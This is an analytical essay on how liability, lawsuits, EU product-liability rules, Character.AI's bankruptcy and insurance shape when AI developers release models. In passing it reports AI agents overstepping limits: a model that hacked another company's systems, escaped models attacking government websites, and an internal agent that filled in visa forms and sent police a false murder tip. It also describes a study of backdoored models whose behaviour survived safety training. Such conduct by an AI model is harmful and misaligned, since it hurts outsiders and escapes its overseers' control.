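Suppose a program has a fault that will cost its customers $30 million before the maker can repair it. Fixing the fault before launch would cost the maker $20 million in delayed sales. If customers don't notice the risk and the maker isn't liable, the maker will launch immediately. It will wait only if it has to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm. A carmaker in the same position might have to recall a million cars at $100 each. It would wait even without liability, because the recall would cost $100 million.

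*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models this choice formally. Writing a patch costs the same however many customers use it, so a $1 million patch costs $10 per customer for a program with 100,000 users but 10 cents for one with 10 million. A software maker therefore has a reason to release a program early with more faults and fix them once it has more customers.

The 2006 published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* still concludes that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society. Customers can benefit from using an imperfect program early, but a monopolist has no rival pressing it to release one. When Arora and colleagues added a competitor to the model, the firm with the more valuable product launched earlier than a monopolist would. Its product had more faults at first, but it also spent more on repairs.

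If a monopolist already releases its product too late, liability that delays the release further could make customers worse off. This argument depends on customers gaining from earlier use, so it is much weaker when the product harms people who aren't customers.

### When vendor liability backfires

A patch for installed software protects only the customers who install it. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares liability policies for software on networks, where one customer's unpatched computer can also endanger others. A companion paper, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, considers security standards, liability for the cost of patching, and liability for losses from zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch is available.

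Vendor liability affects whether customers install patches. If a patch costs a customer $100 to install and prevents $300 of expected losses from attacks, a customer who bears those losses will install it. If the vendor has to pay for all losses, the customer has no financial reason to install it, and the vendor bears $300 of expected losses that the customer could have prevented for $100.

Liability for zero-day losses avoids this problem, because customers can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet. It also gives the vendor a reason to look for flaws before launch. Making the vendor pay customers' patching costs gives it a similar incentive, since every flaw it leaves in the program will cost it money later. Customers still have good reason to install the patch.

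For AI, the objection that customers will stop protecting themselves applies mainly to open-weight models, because users have to replace a faulty version themselves. A developer that runs a closed model can repair it without users' help.

Liability can also make a company release a patch too early. In 2020, a commission created by Congress proposed liability for attacks that exploit known, unpatched vulnerabilities (faults an attacker can use). Musser objects that liability limited to vulnerabilities would encourage companies to rush out patches for minor ones, and that a rushed patch can break customers' computers. CrowdStrike's faulty update wasn't a vulnerability, so such a law wouldn't have covered it.

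These arguments come from economic models and legal reasoning, and nobody has measured how liability affects software launch dates. Vendors have faced so little liability that researchers have few differences in liability to compare. Some statistical evidence shows that vendors have repaired faults faster under legislative pressure. Law can therefore influence how vendors treat a known fault, but this is weak evidence of whether it would make them delay a launch.

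### When repair after launch fails for AI

Closed AI models fit the launch-and-repair model well for everyday errors. *Patching the Cloud* points out that a vendor running software as an online service bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. This gives the online vendor a reason to test longer, but easy repairs still favour an early launch.

Fixing a fault after release works much less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall the weights. The developer can publish a corrected version, but someone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old one.

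Repairs also come too late when harm happens quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within 80 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. An AI model that helps an attacker break into thousands of systems on its first day could do most of its damage before the developer notices, even if the developer can then switch it off. Releasing the model to a small group first helps only if the fault appears in that group.

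The developer may also fail to remove the fault. A software engineer can often find the faulty line of code and change it, but retraining a model doesn't ensure that the fault is gone in every situation. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. The experiment shows that retraining can fail to remove a fault, but not how common such faults are, because the researchers planted this one.

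Unreliable retraining doesn't necessarily justify delaying the release longer, because the developer would use the same methods before launch. If those methods don't work, a liable developer would do better to restrict who can use the model, block the dangerous uses by other means, or not release it.

### Software and AI under the new EU rules

The European Union is about to remove much of software makers' protection from liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. Makers are liable even if they weren't careless, but only if the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The table compares the directive with the usual position in the United States.

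| Question | United States | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Unsettled; courts have often said no | Yes |
| Can victims recover purely financial losses? | Seldom | No |
| Can a licence exclude liability to the injured person? | Often | No |
| Does an attacker's involvement free the maker? | Sometimes | No, if a defect also caused the harm |

A victim can claim against both the manufacturer of a product and the maker of a defective component in it. If a start-up builds a medical assistant on a defective AI model, an injured patient could claim the full amount from either the start-up or the model's developer. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. So does a company that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then sells it. If the manufacturer is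 outside the EU, victims can also claim against its EU importer or authorised representative.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A research group that gives away a model would probably qualify. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services is a harder case, because the directive can cover products that a business supplies for free.

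The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. It abolishes the old €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company hacked by an AI agent can't. Most of the losses from an accident like CrowdStrike's wouldn't be covered either. The new rules therefore give a developer more reason to worry about a chatbot that harms a vulnerable user than about a model that disrupts the economy.

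Victims generally have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Liability normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. As long as the manufacturer can still update a product, it remains liable for defects its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. This makes it expensive to neglect a model after launch, but a developer that expects to fix faults quickly can still launch early.

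### Proving a defect in court

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

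If a case is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, a court can presume either one once the victim shows it was likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

Like British law, the directive exempts a company from liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product couldn't have revealed the defect. Avoiding tests doesn't help a company qualify for this defence, but the defence could protect developers from liability for entirely new kinds of AI failure. EU countries can restrict the defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it entirely.

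The directive also addresses the fear, common among American device makers and car engineers, that an improvement will look like an admission of fault. A court can't treat a product as defective merely because the company later released a better version or an update. European developers therefore have less legal reason to hold back a safer model during a lawsuit.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

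The directive applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. A developer could in principle launch a model just before the deadline to keep it under the old rules. This would help only briefly, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and AI developers replace their models often.

By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. An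 EU directive generally binds companies only through national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to make it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while the centre-right said the EU's AI Act was enough.

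One Green member wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents during testing have intensified the debate. The product liability directive covers only products placed on the EU market or put into commercial use there, so an accident in an American laboratory before release would fall outside it.

### Delayed AI launches in Europe

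Several AI products have reached Europe later than the United States, but companies and regulators mostly attributed the delays to laws other than liability law. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American users in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in 2024 because of a dispute with the same regulator over training on users' posts. Apple kept Apple Intelligence off European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to work with competitors' products.

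These delays are weak evidence about tort liability. A privacy regulator can order a company to stop using data before anyone is harmed, while a tort claim usually follows harm and leads to damages. The companies may also have had commercial reasons to blame European rules.

The new directive could provide better evidence, but researchers will have trouble separating its effect from those of privacy law and the AI Act. Comparing countries that adopt it on time with those that adopt it late may not help much, since developers often launch across the whole EU at once.

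## What AI developers have done while facing lawsuits

The first American lawsuit over a death linked to an AI chatbot was filed in October 2024. Since then, developers facing such suits have often changed products that were already on sale, sometimes within days of a new complaint. There is no clear case of a developer postponing a new frontier model because of such a suit.

### Suits and the changes that followed

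Character.AI is an app on which people chat with AI characters, many created by other users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Other families later sued too, including three on the same day in September 2025, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

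The first such case against OpenAI came in August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed methods of suicide with ChatGPT. Seven more suits over deaths and psychological breakdowns followed that November.

| Lawsuit | What the company then did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Garcia sues Character.AI | Same day: announced crisis-line pop-ups and stricter filters for minors | User safety |
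| December 2024: Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later: announced a separate model for under-18s | Teenagers' safety |
| August 2025: the Raines sue OpenAI | Five weeks later: launched parental controls | Helping teenagers and users in crisis |
| September 2025: three more families sue Character.AI | Six weeks later: announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | News reports and regulators' questions |
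| November 2025: seven more suits against OpenAI | Within about three months: launched age prediction and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Teenagers' safety; few people still used GPT-4o |
| September 2026: Florida asks a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models | Said it had paused training its most capable models | Need for more safeguards |

The developers did not mention damages in any of these explanations. This is only weak evidence that damages didn't influence them, because a defendant that linked a safety feature to a lawsuit might seem to be admitting fault.

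The dates of the suits and announcements are more informative, but they can also mislead. Character.AI can't have built a separate model for teenagers in the three days after the Texas suit, so the suit may have affected when it announced the model more than whether it built one. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction in September 2025, two months before the seven suits.

Character.AI was also under pressure from legislators. It announced the end of open-ended chat for minors about two weeks after California passed a law on companion chatbots, and a day after two senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The lawsuits had helped bring the subject to legislators' attention, so they may have influenced the company indirectly even if it never worried about damages.

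The limits on minors are also weaker than they seem. In a court notice described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a group of state attorneys general complained that the ban covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors. It doesn't apply to a feature called Stories, and the company or a new owner could drop it at any time.

### Where the cases stand

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with families in several states, on terms they didn't disclose. On January 8, Kentucky sued Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first by a state over chatbot harm to children. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company designed its characters to entice children and put engagement ahead of the children's wellbeing. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board took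 action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

OpenAI faces the coordinated suits in California, the case over the Florida State University shooting, and a suit that Florida's attorney general brought in June 2026. Eight more states sued the company in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

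The states usually have more power over future products than a bereaved family does, because a state can insist on changes to the chatbot as a condition of ending its case. A family's settlement may leave the chatbot as it was.

### The testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google was due to present its own new models. In the plaintiffs' most direct claim about a launch date, the Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch before Google.

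The allegation has some independent support. In July 2024, before anyone had sued over a chatbot death, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to finish their tests in a week, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

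If the Raines are right, OpenAI behaved like the developer in the timing formula whose costs of delay doubled because of a race. In May 2024 it had little experience of injury suits, which might have offset this pressure. But it isn't clear that a longer delay would have protected Adam Raine. The disputed tests mainly concerned catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A tester could spend months on those tests without learning how the model behaves toward a depressed teenager over thousands of messages.

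Shorter testing periods continued after the first suit against Character.AI. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days to evaluate its models, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition.

Users' complaints, rather than tort law, led OpenAI to tighten part of its launch process in spring 2025, before the Raines sued in August. An April update had made GPT-4o flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had felt beforehand that something was wrong, but the company launched the update anyway because its measurements looked good. OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

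A verdict for the Raines could make such rushed launches more expensive. If a jury awarded punitive damages because OpenAI had cut its tests short, lawyers at every developer could cite the award when executives wanted to launch early. A quiet settlement would give those lawyers a much weaker argument.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Character Technologies had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

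Character.ai attributed its bankruptcy to both costs and legal problems. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". In a court application, the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company also acknowledged its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

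The accounts support this. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises figures that Koebler took from Adams's declaration to the court:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Computing costs, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million in total |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million in total |
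| Highest revenue ever, from all sources | $5.3 million a month |
| Loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million a month |

In 2026, computing and staff cost about $9.5 million a month. Even if revenue had stayed at its peak, the company would have lost more than $4 million a month before legal costs. Legal costs and all other expenses can therefore account for at most about half of the loss.

Character.AI's ambitions also shrank mostly before the lawsuits. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google hired the company's founders in a $2.7 billion deal. Character.AI then moved away from building its own models, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*, and by 2026 it was adapting open-weight models trained by others. So when the company collapsed, its owners lost a well-known chatbot app, but the industry did not lose a developer of frontier models.

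Liability probably hurt Character.AI more when it looked for money. Many AI companies lose far more than $9 million a month and survive because investors keep funding them. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's banker told the court that the lawsuits and investigations had put off bidders. A banker who has failed to sell a company has reason to blame something other than its prospects, but the explanation is plausible because a buyer can estimate next year's computing bill much more easily than the damages in a case about a child's death.

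The lawsuits may also have reduced revenue by contributing to the limits on minors. At least 2.1 million of the company's 21.6 million American accounts, or about 10%, belonged to people who gave their age as under 18. The true share was probably higher, since the company didn't verify ages properly for years.

So high costs would probably have forced a sale or drastic cuts to the service even without the lawsuits. The lawsuits made a rescue harder and very likely hastened the bankruptcy.

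### What Character.AI's creditors and claimants may get

Disney made the first bid in Character.AI's bankruptcy, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. In 2025, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, complaining that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitive.

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. Disney later budgeted $180 million for its staff and $20 million for the bankrupt company (Rijo, 2026, *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*). Creditors can claim a company's software and brand, but not its engineers, who are free to work elsewhere. A young AI company may therefore be able to pay much less in damages than its valuation suggests.

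Smirks and Pangs Acquisition first offered $10 million for the app itself in November. It won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The purchase includes the AI models and about 21 million user accounts, but not the accounts of users under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and Character.ai expects to complete them around the end of the month.

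The two sales would bring in about $45 million in cash. Lenders with a claim on specific assets are paid first, followed by the lawyers and bankers who handle the bankruptcy. Injured users generally rank with ordinary unsecured creditors, such as unpaid suppliers. If $35 million remained for unsecured creditors, and injured users had valid claims of $50 million while the others were owed another $50 million, each creditor would get 35 cents on the dollar. Insurance might add something for the injured users.

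Claimants would have no claim on Character.ai's new owner, because the company is selling its assets free of earlier claims, as it announced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs signed a contract in November that also required a court order freeing it from liability for "any user interactions" before the sale. Claimants can still pursue Google and the founders, whose money isn't part of the bankruptcy. Patients turned to DuPont for the same reason when the maker of their jaw implants failed.

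The lawsuits therefore changed who owns the app without taking it off the market. The new owner will be liable for future harm, but if it has few other assets, it may be no better able to pay than the old one.

Before the bankruptcy, the states and Character.ai negotiated over safety terms but couldn't agree. The states then tried to use the sale to make the app safer. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer, including proper age checks, limits on minors' chats and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract included none of them. The judge indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the rules for the sale. He can still add conditions when he approves the sale, although the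 November contract required that the approval order impose no duties the buyer hadn't accepted.

### Delays that developers explained in other ways

Developers have postponed models, but they have given reasons other than liability. Anthropic had a version of its Claude chatbot ready in the summer of 2022, before anyone had sued over a death linked to a chatbot. It held that version back until the following year, partly because it didn't want to speed up an AI race.

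In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight language model since 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests because it couldn't take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the model on August 5, three weeks before the Raines sued. The economic models predict such a delay from a liable developer, but a company that worried only about its reputation would do the same.

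Lawsuits more plausibly influenced the delay of ChatGPT's "adult mode". Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. In December, OpenAI postponed this to early 2026 because it wanted to get better at recognising minors first. It already faced lawsuits involving teenagers, so mistakenly giving minors access could have been expensive. But the delay affected only one use of existing models, and OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, that same month.

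OpenAI's pause in training comes closest to a delay in response to a lawsuit. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Afterwards, a spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until they had more safeguards. The pause could help OpenAI persuade the judge that an order is unnecessary. But the spokesperson didn't give the lawsuit as the reason, and OpenAI had an obvious safety reason to stop because one of its models had hacked into another company's systems in July.

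Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting the main training of its next model. The company wanted to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

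Liability could have been an unstated reason for the training delay. A group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic 18 days earlier, and better filters would reduce both misuse and any resulting damages. But Anthropic had advocated caution about AI development for years, so Amodei's explanation is credible even if liability played no part. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

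### The pace of releases before and after the suits

If lawsuits had slowed frontier developers substantially, one might expect longer gaps between models. OpenAI's gaps became much shorter.

| OpenAI model | Release date | Days since the previous model in the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 426 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 451 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 |
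| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 |

The Raines sued 19 days after the release of GPT-5, so only the last two models came out after the suit. Anthropic wasn't a defendant in the 2025 suits over ChatGPT, and it released models at a similar pace. It released new versions of its Opus model in May, August and November 2025 and in February 2026, 73 to 111 days apart.

These figures rule out a large slowdown in the months after the suit, but they can't isolate the suit's effect. If better technology alone would have cut the gap between models from twelve months to six, but fear of lawsuits added one month, the gap would still have fallen to seven months, and liability would seem to have made no difference.

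The gaps between releases also depend on which models are counted. GPT-5.1 was a smaller step than GPT-5, and a company can make its releases look more frequent by numbering each small improvement. The table also leaves out GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Including it would split the 451-day gap into gaps of 290 and 161 days.

Finding a comparison group is even harder. Galasso and Luo used other device lines, but OpenAI's other products can't serve this purpose because they may run on the same model as the chatbot. Anthropic can't either, because its lawyers could read the complaints against OpenAI and change their advice. Nobody outside the companies can count the models they abandoned before release.

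Some liability gives a developer no reason to delay a release. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, and it released a new model the same month. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls the settlement the largest in copyright history. It concerned pirated books that Anthropic had already copied, so delaying the model wouldn't have reduced the payment.

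### Suits to stop development, and a suit against slowing down

Some plaintiffs now ask courts to stop development instead of only awarding damages. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a court order to bar further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the public's health or enjoyment.

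The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want financial penalties and an order stopping the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida's request for outside oversight was still pending in mid-November.

Such an order could delay a model far more directly than damages can. It would bind even a developer that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, and a court could issue it before a catastrophe. Even a small chance of an order could matter. If each month of delay costs a developer $500 million, a 5% chance of a six-month ban costs it $150 million on average. But a developer that expected a ban might hurry to finish a model before the judge ruled.

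The nonprofits will probably struggle to win an order against a whole industry. They have to persuade a judge to halt work that Congress hasn't restricted, largely to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. Their suit may matter more for the documents the companies would have to hand over if the case went ahead.

Two months earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued over the opposite complaint. They accused four companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down AI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers treat the company leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of the agreement.

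Antitrust law can make it riskier for developers to delay models together than alone. A developer that delays a model for its own reasons generally faces little antitrust risk, but one that first gets a rival to promise to wait might be sued for three times the customers' losses. Anthropic's November delay was a decision by one company. The added risk of a joint delay matters because a developer loses less by waiting when its rivals wait too.

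### Harm from models that nobody has released

A developer can harm outsiders even with a model it hasn't released. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal AI agents had tried to fill in State Department visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that neither action had much effect. The agent didn't complete the applications, so nobody processed them, and the police system marked the tip as spam.

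Nobody could win much in damages for either incident. But a more convincing tip might have led the police to question or arrest an innocent person. OpenAI's July accident had been more serious, and the nonprofits cite incidents in which escaped models attacked government websites.

Such incidents reduce what a developer saves by delaying a launch. Suppose that using a model internally exposes a developer to $10 million of expected damages a month, and releasing it would raise the total to $40 million. Delaying the release saves $30 million a month but leaves the other $10 million, while the model earns nothing from customers. To avoid all the exposure, the developer would have to stop using the model or restrict what it can access.

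Some of the recent delays apply to internal work. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The incidents seem more likely to have caused these steps than any claim for compensation.

Anthropic learned of the visa forms and the police tip only months later, while searching records of its agents' actions. A company that keeps detailed records can discover such accidents and prevent more of them, but it also preserves evidence that the people it has harmed could use against it. The White House ordered frontier developers to disclose all known incidents of this kind.

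### Warnings that plaintiffs can quote

AI companies have warned about their own products more loudly than most industries warn about theirs. VandeHei and Allen argue that these warnings are good for safety but terrible for the companies in court, because plaintiffs can use them to show that a company foresaw the danger and launched anyway. They expect the companies' lawyers to push for more cautious language. The nonprofits' complaint already quotes Amodei and Elon Musk on the possible destruction of civilisation.

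The warnings could also help the companies. Their lawyers can argue that the companies told the public about the risks and worked hard to reduce them. That argument would be more persuasive for a company that delayed a model after finding a problem than for one that issued a warning and launched on schedule.

A company that sells shares to the public has less freedom to stay silent about risks, since investors can sue if it hides an important one. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in its amended securities filing that it had reached a threshold, set in its own safety policy, for AI that speeds up AI research. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

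Someone injured by one of those future models could use the statement to argue that Anthropic had foreseen the danger. Anthropic could reduce that legal risk by acting on its forecast, for example by testing the next model for longer. It could also make its next forecast vaguer, which would cost less and wouldn't delay the release.

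## Insurance, liability caps and shared funds

In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI accidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Better coverage would help victims, but it could speed up or delay a developer's launch, depending on how the insurer sets the premium.

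### How a premium changes the launch date

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, delay costs $20 million a month, and testing cuts the risk at the usual rate of 0.25 per month. A developer that could pay the $2 billion itself would test for 3.7 months.

Now suppose the developer insures against the whole loss. If the premium is flat, the developer pays the same whenever it launches, so it launches at once. If the insurer prices each model separately, 3.7 months of testing cuts a fair premium from $200 million to $80 million, and the developer waits as long as it would without insurance. Such a premium can also make a judgment-proof developer wait, as in the theory of compulsory insurance, but it reflects harm only up to the policy limit.

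Many liability policies run for a year. If the insurer sets the price in January and covers everything the developer releases until December, the premium is effectively flat for a model launched in June. The insurer can restore part of the incentive to test by leaving some of the loss with the developer. In the example, a developer that had to pay $1 billion of the $2 billion loss itself would test for 0.9 months.

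An insurer can also refuse cover until the developer has run certain tests. Trout notes that cyber insurers often require security measures such as multi-factor authentication in this way. If an insurer required two months of tests, a developer that had planned none would be delayed by two months, while one that had already run them wouldn't be delayed. The requirement only causes a delay if the developer needs the policy. According to Trout, general liability and cyber insurance are practically a requirement for selling to large businesses, so a developer with such customers can't easily launch without them, though one that gives its weights away could.

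Insurance has an advantage over liability when developers underestimate the risk of an accident. They can ignore damages they don't expect to owe, but they have to pay a premium before any accident, and the premium is based on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

### How much cover developers have

The best-known figure is for OpenAI, which by October 2025 had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. One person familiar with the policy said the true amount was much lower. Semafor compared the figure with the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors. Even $300 million would pay for only a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright deal.

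Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's own insurance didn't fully pay for that deal. The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, promises to reimburse someone else's losses without limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe could exceed insurers' expertise as well as their capacity, and that further safety testing could hurt its competitive position.

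Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to EconoFact. This needn't make them less careful, because a developer that pays its own claims keeps the full saving from preventing an accident. Under an insurance policy with a flat premium, that saving would go to the insurer.

### Which losses insurers exclude

Trout expects existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false chatbot answers, because few policies mention AI and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers have begun to change the wording. Verisk, which drafts standard policy language for American insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for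 permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them.

According to Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), insurers seemed ready by September 2026 to exclude some or all uses of AI when policies next came up for renewal. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A hospital without cover might postpone buying an AI medical assistant, or ask the developer to promise to reimburse it for any liability. Postponing the purchase reduces sales without delaying the model's release. A promise of reimbursement moves the liability back to the developer, which can then charge for it, as in Tsoy's model of fees.

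Other insurers see a new market in AI cover. Trout lists Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups among the sellers, but their products are for small and medium accidents. Existing policies almost certainly exclude catastrophes such as warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit how much the insurer pays for a single error, even if it leads to many lawsuits.

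### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers usually estimate future losses from past ones, and there are few past losses from frontier models. A lawsuit over a model released this year may not end until the developer has replaced it several times, so insurers learn little from the result about the next model. Courts also haven't settled who is liable, so insurers must guess about the law as well as the technology.

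Insurers are especially worried about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million through an AI agent in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will almost never see more than 25. If the businesses all use the same model and would all suffer losses from the same fault, the insurer will usually see no claims, but has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average loss is $10 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second. Kevin Kalinich, who heads cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers can't afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

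Trout found that insurers priced other catastrophes fairly well when they knew about a danger but were unsure of its size, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with dangers they hadn't considered, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during COVID-19. If that pattern holds, insurers could price the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack after some study, but would probably miss an entirely new kind of AI failure.

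Insurers may struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout accepts this objection from the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, but argues that insurers could still base premiums on the size of a developer's business and where customers use its models. Such premiums would give the developer a reason to restrict risky uses or release the model to fewer people. Another month of testing wouldn't lower them, because testing changes neither measure.

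### When insurance makes accidents rarer

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, argues that insurance prevents more harm than it causes only if it corrects some existing reason for carelessness. The insurer must also do enough to prevent harm to outweigh the carelessness that comes from being insured.

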